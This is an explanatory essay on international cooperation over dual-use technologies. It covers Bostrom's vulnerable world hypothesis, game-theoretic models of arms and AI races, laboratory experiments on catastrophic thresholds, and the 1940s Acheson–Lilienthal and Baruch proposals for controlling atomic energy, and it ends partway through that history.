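# International cooperation on dual-use technologies, and how far it decides between a flourishing future and catastrophe

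## The claim that cooperation among nations decides the outcome

A *dual-use technology* has both beneficial civilian uses and military or otherwise destructive ones. Nuclear fission is the classic case. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and neutrons that can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and turns the heat into electricity, while in a bomb the reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a weapon. Engineered microbes are a newer case. Drug makers grow bacteria that carry the human gene for insulin, and similar genetic engineering skills could help someone make a virus that spreads faster or escapes a vaccine.

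Governments that fear one another's weapons sometimes agree to limit making, holding or using them, which is called *arms control*. The parties may keep most of their arsenals, and they need not trust each other. They rely instead on *verification*, which means checking that the others comply, for example with inspectors at a factory or seals and cameras on a store of uranium. A state can also check without permission, by photographing another's missile silos from orbit or detecting an underground nuclear test on its own seismometers. Diplomats call such methods *national technical means*. Verification guards above all against *breakout*, a secret or sudden violation by which one party hopes to gain a lead before the others can respond. The *response window* is the time the others have to respond before that lead becomes decisive. The longer it is, the more flaws in the inspections the parties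 can tolerate.

### From the technology to world politics

A common argument in the study of global risk starts from dual-use technology and ends with a conclusion about international relations:

1. Some dual-use technologies offer very large gains and can do very large harm.
2. The harm crosses borders, so a state cannot protect itself by regulating only its own laboratories and armed forces.
3. States compete, and a state that fears falling behind has reason to take risks it would otherwise refuse.
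4. Whether the century goes very well or very badly therefore depends largely on whether states can restrain one another and share the gains.

The first three steps are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. Nuclear weapons clearly have the capacity for harm, but the largest gains and harms from engineered organisms and advanced AI are still forecasts. The step about borders is the easiest to support. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts how fallout from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, poisoned islanders downwind and Japanese fishermen at sea. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) add in *The Era of Global Risk* that travel, the internet and supply chains now spread a disaster in one region to the rest of the world. In the book's preface, Rees asks how much sovereignty nations will have to yield to bodies like the International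 Atomic Energy Agency. As for competition, many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Game theorists have modelled how strong such pressure is and when rivals can escape it.

The fourth step is an inference that also requires the premise that nothing else decides the outcome first. The physics of the technology, luck, or the dominance of a single state might decide it. Most of the serious disagreement is about this premise. What counts as going "very well" or "very badly" is also a question of value, which no measurement can answer.

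### What counts as catastrophe, and what as utopia

Writers on these subjects usually use *existential catastrophe* to mean either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom's definition covers the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and puts the chance of one within the next century at one in six. Journalists often report that figure as the chance of extinction, a mistake Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain about in *Democratising Risk*. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that humanity survives.

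The category is wider than extinction because some futures with survivors look about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently, and a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In the second case, nobody could be certain shortly after the takeover that it was permanent, so nobody could be sure that a catastrophe in this sense had happened. Greaves therefore leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value, meaning how much worse the event makes the future look when the possible outcomes are weighted by their probabilities.

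Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Descriptions of the good future are usually vaguer than those of the bad one, but Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives some detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He offers educated guesses about what could follow from AI systems that surpass Nobel laureates in most fields and run in millions of copies. Such systems might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Deaths from cancer could fall by 95 per cent or more, and the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. In a "dream scenario", the economies of developing countries would grow by 20 per cent a year, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade.

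Amodei's essay supports only part of the claim about cooperation. He expects AI to improve health fairly directly, but sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy. He therefore proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies secures a lead in AI, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, and offers a share of the benefits to countries that join, until the adversaries are better off giving up the contest. Under this plan states share the benefits, but restraint comes, at least at first, from the coalition's superior strength.

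Because one technology may lead to either future, civilisation can face what Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, calls a *great downside dilemma*. It must decide whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it succeeds but may end civilisation if it fails. Baum's historical example is the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some of the physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance exceptionally small and went ahead, though their report on the question called further work "highly desirable".

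A prospective example is stratospheric geoengineering, which would inject particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles drop out within five or ten years, so somebody must keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures would rise rapidly just when the survivors were least able to cope. For artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason across many domains, Baum asks how people should judge a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population. The expected population is the same with or without the machine, so it is little help in deciding. Baum thinks the answer depends on the size of the risk and on how bad life would be without the technology. Desperate people gamble more readily, so keeping humanity out of desperate circumstances is one way to reduce the danger.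 Some technologies, such as fusion power, could bring large benefits with no comparable downside.

Baum mostly writes as though civilisation made one choice, but in practice several governments choose separately. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a variation on the Trinity story. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and another ten years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. This hypothetical case shows how having a rival can make a gamble look reasonable, even if neither side would take it without one.

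### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper is the best-known attempt to turn this thought into a general argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn one yet because we have been lucky, and he notes that we cannot uninvent a technology.

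Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have the usual wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

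Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability by how the disaster comes about:

- *Easy nukes (Type 1).* Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual suffices. If anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city. With a contagious organism, a single release might kill billions.
- *Safe first strike (Type 2a).* A few powerful states have the means of devastation and strong incentives to use them. Had Cold War submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have come through largely unharmed, and mutual fear could have started the war.
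- *Worse global warming (Type 2b).* Very many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the same emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
- *Surprising strangelets (Type 0).* Nobody means any harm, but the technology has a hidden flaw, as when a physics experiment sets off a reaction that consumes the planet.

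Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology would be an unrealistic and extremely damaging way to protect such a world. Changing people's motives would not help much either, since even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from technologies that make it easy by only 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves two general remedies. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by computers and officials. At about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The second remedy is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse. In the first-strike case, a world authority could order every nuclear weapon dismantled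 and send inspectors everywhere, or keep its own arsenal in case a state rearmed.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it only partly supports the claim about cooperation. Coordination between states is the central remedy where states themselves have reason to strike, and it helps where one government's lax controls could let a pathogen escape and spread to other countries. It would not prevent a disaster caused by a technology's hidden flaw, because Bostrom defines that case as one in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead. Bostrom also notes that the governance need not be consensual, since for this purpose alone a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

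Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a black ball appears and cooperate then. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An agreement takes years to negotiate and set up, and a new vulnerability might leave much less time.

### Objections and replies

Global surveillance and world government could create a lasting tyranny, which on Greaves's account would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The researchers Cremer and Kemp think the danger is greater than Bostrom allows. They describe a "stomp reflex", the habit governments have of seizing emergency powers under threat and keeping them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after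 the attacks of September 2001, and the nuclear threat had already led it to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also point out that the most likely makers of dangerous technology, such as militaries and large technology firms, often control surveillance too.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. He admits that such safeguards might not work in practice. Ćirković warns in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule may itself produce people who want to see the world destroyed, in which case harsh policing would enlarge the group it is supposed to contain. The main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel, so the claim is little more than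 a plausible conjecture.

The objection is much stronger against universal surveillance than against agreements between states. Inspectors who count missiles or visit enrichment plants do not need to watch private citizens. Bostrom too is unsure that domestic surveillance would help against dangers that come from governments, and thinks it could just as easily worsen conflict between them. One can reject the freedom tag and still think that rivals need to restrain each other.

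Cremer and Kemp's second complaint is about the picture of the future behind the argument, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the hope of moving beyond present human biology), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome contains the most total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). On Bostrom's earlier definitions, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, though few people would agree. Cremer and Kemp argue that anyone who starts from this approach will treat dangerous technology as something the world must manage, and will hardly consider leaving it alone. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification as a case where states did leave a technology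 alone, and they want citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks are worth running.

This criticism of the definitions is fair, but it weakens the vulnerable world argument less, because that argument's threshold of 15 per cent of the population doesn't assume a utopia. Bostrom also favours some selective restraint, for example on laser methods of enriching uranium. Ćirković takes the point about choice further and suggests that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that they can identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. But a moratorium also has to bind rivals. If Cremer and Kemp are right that humanity should forgo some technologies, agreement between states matters at least as much as before, though its content and who gets a say in it would change. The weather convention is encouraging, but it was an easy case because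 the military value of rain-making was doubtful.

A historian would probably object first that diplomacy may deserve less credit than physics and luck. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and Bostrom credits treaties with only part of the restraint that has kept the number so low. Governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, but the world survived. Many strategists give much of the credit to missile submarines, which made it nearly impossible to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in a single strike.

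People disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the risk during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller argue that nuclear war was always very unlikely. The physics could also have turned out worse. The designers of Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

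However, technical difficulty and diplomacy overlap as explanations. Because bomb material is scarce and takes large plants to produce, governments had something they could count, guard and inspect. If a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, inspectors would have had nothing useful to look for. The claim that cooperation decides the outcome is therefore most plausible for technologies that only a few states can build, and least plausible where anyone can build them or where a hidden flaw would defeat even careful and united governments.

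## Why rivals race, and when restraint is in their interest

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest version of a technology race, two states each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell in the tables below gives state A's payoff, then state B's, on a scale from 1 for that state's least favourite outcome to 4 for its favourite.

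In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each state would most like to race while the other holds back:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 3. Promises do not help, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own. The states need enforcement that changes the payoffs. If sanctions lower a racing state's payoff by more than 1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other state does.

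In a *stag hunt*, both states like mutual restraint best:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. A state that expects the other to hold back now has no reason to cheat, so no penalty is needed. But a state that expects the other to race should race too. Fear alone can therefore start a race that neither wants, so each state needs assurance that the other will hold back. If we treat the payoffs as amounts, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If holding back alone were much worse for A, say −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure of B's restraint.

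*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example of how officials can misjudge such a choice. In 1903 a British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It favoured building, but left out the possibility that neither country would build.

Jervis describes a third game, Chicken, in which the worst outcome for each side is that both race. Each would rather give way than let that happen, but hopes to frighten the other into giving way first. A shared danger can therefore lead to threats as well as caution.

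Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the race to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma case for racing because racing raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen if each state expects the other to deploy a dangerous system anyway, and a disaster would hit both equally. Each would then expect much the same disaster whether or not it went first, so the size of the disaster would give it a reason to wait only if waiting made the disaster less likely.

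### Repeated play and the security dilemma

States usually deal with each other many times, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other cheats, and then races forever. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later one. Cheating leaves it no better off overall if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

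*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses ways to "lengthen the shadow of the future", which means making later rounds count for more. States also have to be able to tell whether the others are cooperating. Jervis recommends inspections and splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can see what the other has done before it risks much more. But the information that proves compliance may also help an enemy choose targets (the transparency–security trade-off). Repetition also offers little protection against a technology that could give one side a decisive lead in a single step, since the victim may have no later round to retaliate in.

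Even states that want only to keep what they have may alarm each other. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe, which Jervis calls the *security dilemma*. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". He was right about the danger to Britain, but the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

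The dilemma's severity depends partly on how much a state would suffer if its partner cheated. A state that could survive being cheated can safely wait for clear evidence. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

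Jervis also asks whether attack is easier than defence, and whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The worst case is when attack is easier and the weapons look alike, because peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, rivals can still feel safe with roughly equal forces, and Jervis thinks most of history was like this. If attack is easier but the weapons are distinguishable, peaceful states can show their intentions by what they don't buy, and they get some warning of aggression. The safest case is when defence is easier and everyone can see which weapons are defensive.

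The type of weapon strongly affects whether rivals race. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's missiles, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. But submarine missiles cannot easily destroy other submarines, so each side can build as many as it needs to deter an attack and largely ignore the other's total. Leaders' beliefs matter too. In 1914 they expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. Governments have even less evidence for judging a technology that does not exist yet.

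*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences others claim. The games do show why two peaceful governments might race, but not whether any particular pair of governments is peaceful. Jervis recalls that Britain wrongly believed Hitler was.

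### The dispute over relative gains

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that such states can often cooperate without a world government. Cooperation is easier when they share interests, expect to deal with each other again and can identify cheats. International institutions can help by providing information.

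In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) replied that this approach misunderstands how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, discourages cooperation. A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer if the deal would benefit its partner more. Lieshout explains that a state's security ultimately depends on how its capabilities compare with those of other states, so it cares more about preventing a decline in that relative position than about its own gain.

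In the stag hunt table, a state that races alone gets 3 while the other gets 1, a lead of 2 points. Suppose each state adds to its payoff a fraction of any lead it has and subtracts the same fraction of any lead the other has. Once that fraction exceeds one half, racing alone is worth more than 4, the value of mutual restraint. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance is no longer enough to secure restraint.

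Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), agreed that such fears can block cooperation but traced them to the threat of war. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs. When war would do little enough damage to be a real option, a state has to worry that its partner will turn a larger gain into military power and attack. It can accept an unequal deal if war would be too damaging to fight.

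Charles Glaser went further in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). He accepted that states must look after their own security but denied that this generally favours competition. An arms race is risky too, since a state may lose it or frighten its opponent into attacking. Cooperation can therefore serve a state's own interests better, even if it also makes the opponent safer. Jervis had given an example from around 1960, when some American analysts thought that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

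I find Powell's reply especially useful for dual-use technology.

 

Medical uses of a technology may enrich one country more than its neighbour without endangering the neighbour, but a lead in weapons might endanger it. Nuclear deterrence makes war between great powers very destructive, so they should worry less about unequal gains, unless the new technology could disarm the other side.

### A race in which safety costs speed

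A laboratory can go slightly faster by testing slightly less, an option missing from the payoff tables, which treat racing as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small a team can win by choosing a lower safety level than its rivals.

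Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount ε:

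- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/µ.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its technology is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n*.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice, so the gain and the loss must be equal. This gives *s* = µ/(*ne*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*ne*).

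With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Safety falls as teams are added because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness. Halving the enmity, *e*, removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five.

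More information can make things worse. At maximum enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win any other way. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader chooses a safety level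 of Δ/*e*, the highest at which overtaking is not worthwhile for the runner-up. With a lead of 0.1 and maximum enmity, the leader accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster, however capable both teams are. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, lack both reasons to take risks, because they cannot tell that they are weak or that a rival is close.

Nobody knows µ or *e* for a real race, so these percentages are not forecasts. They depend heavily on enmity; with two uninformed teams and µ = 1, there is no risk unless *e* exceeds one half. A government that understood "disaster" to mean human extinction would have little reason to consider a rival's victory nearly as bad, though it might if it expected the rival to subjugate it permanently. The teams in the model also cannot withdraw or make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reduce the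 danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

In that model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states and adds a number *m* for the race's *decisiveness*. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). With a lead of 0.5, it wins about 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 10.

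When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states are careful. Risk generally rises with decisiveness. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about *m* = 6 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example. Below that, openness reduces risk, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies mainly to the final stages of a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and takes less care.

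They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

Their evidence on information is weaker. They treat the missile race of the 1950s as a case of private information and a wide apparent gap. Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, yet they kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the space race as a case of public information and a narrow gap. But that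 race began with the launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, on a rocket the Soviet Union had developed as a missile, so the two cases are hardly independent tests of the model.

A leader may also be able to persuade a laggard to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions the pact is self-enforcing, because both sides do better by keeping it.

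### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested in the laboratory whether fear of a shared catastrophe can make people cooperate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play for money in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost money, €15 in the basic version. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but they could break their pledges.

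When the players know that the threshold is 150 chips, the game works like a stag hunt. If the other nine give 15 chips each, the tenth can give 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. The game works like a prisoner's dilemma when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional expensive chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to its buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each player would like the others to buy it.

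Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold | Loss for each player | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold they had to reach to avoid catastrophe, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 gave too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other four had at most a 20 per cent chance. Talking did not prevent this. Roughly four in five players in these groups gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged when the threshold was known.

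In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, each chip reduces the expected loss by €15/*R*, so buying it pays only if *R* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten guaranteed that they would avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With ranges of 140 to 160 and 135 to 165, all 20 groups failed.

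Behaviour fits the theory impressively well, though the evidence is less extensive than it looks. The paper reports on 500 students in five versions of the experiment, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so it probably reuses the same sessions.

In both experiments, players could contribute only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups began with a very uncertain threshold and learned a narrower range for it in round six. Narrowing the range to within 10 per cent of its midpoint improved cooperation but did not reliably prevent catastrophe. Narrowing it to within 30 per cent did not improve cooperation.

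Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of incentives well, because researchers can change the threshold and keep everything else the same. They are much less useful for predicting how often governments will cooperate. The students had equal resources, risked a few euros and had no reason to fear that another player would use the winnings to attack them. Governments answer to voters, armies and industries, and can hide what they are doing. They can also threaten sanctions, offer payments and negotiate for years, which the students could not do.

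The finding about thresholds is still discouraging for dangerous technologies, because nobody can say exactly how capable an AI system would have to be, or how easy a pathogen would have to be to make, before catastrophe followed. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where fear of a threshold is not enough, a treaty has to supply its own incentives, such as restrictions on trade with countries that refuse to join.

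## The Baruch Plan and the failure to control atomic energy, 1944–1949

The first attempt to prevent an atomic arms race began in 1944, before anyone had a bomb. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry to an international body. The Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its first bomb in 1949.

### From Bohr's warning to the United Nations

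The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, but it did not explain how to inspect factories or dispose of bombs. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

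That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They too wanted shared science and international inspection, but few officials gave the problem much thought until the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the weapon to the world in August 1945. In November Bush proposed that governments first share basic science and then admit inspectors, and that the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that. In Moscow in December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

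### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American policy. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and their leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The other three were industrial executives. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

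The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded that inspection alone could not work. If nations could make fuel for reactors and merely promised not to put it in bombs, inspectors would have to judge what each nation intended. A single plant that separated uranium isotopes by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and a body that only policed others would soon fall behind the science. Its staff could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each nation would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

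The consultants therefore proposed that only a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, carry out the dangerous activities. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and of thorium, which a reactor can turn into bomb material. It would run the mines and refineries, the plants that enriched uranium, and the reactors that made plutonium, including the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives.

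Nations and private companies could do the rest. They would need a licence to build research reactors, reactors that made radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and certain power stations, and they would lease the fuel from the Authority. Its engineers would visit these plants to give advice and would notice anything suspicious. Licensed stations would produce about half of all atomic power, and the Authority's own plants would produce the other half while making fuel. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

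This division made cheating much easier to recognise. When nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out where the ore goes. Barnard and colleagues argued that a ban on national mining would make the opening of a mine by any nation a "red light" in itself. The consultants had found a way to distinguish peaceful from military activities by changing who was allowed to carry them out.

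The consultants proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a state which seized those on its own soil would know that its rivals could do the same. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants, since any guard would be too weak to stop the host country's army. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a state that seized plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give other governments time to respond. A state that diverted fuel from a licensed power station would need two or three years to make even a few weapons. The consultants left it to governments to decide how to use the time, and *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes their silence on enforcement as deliberate.

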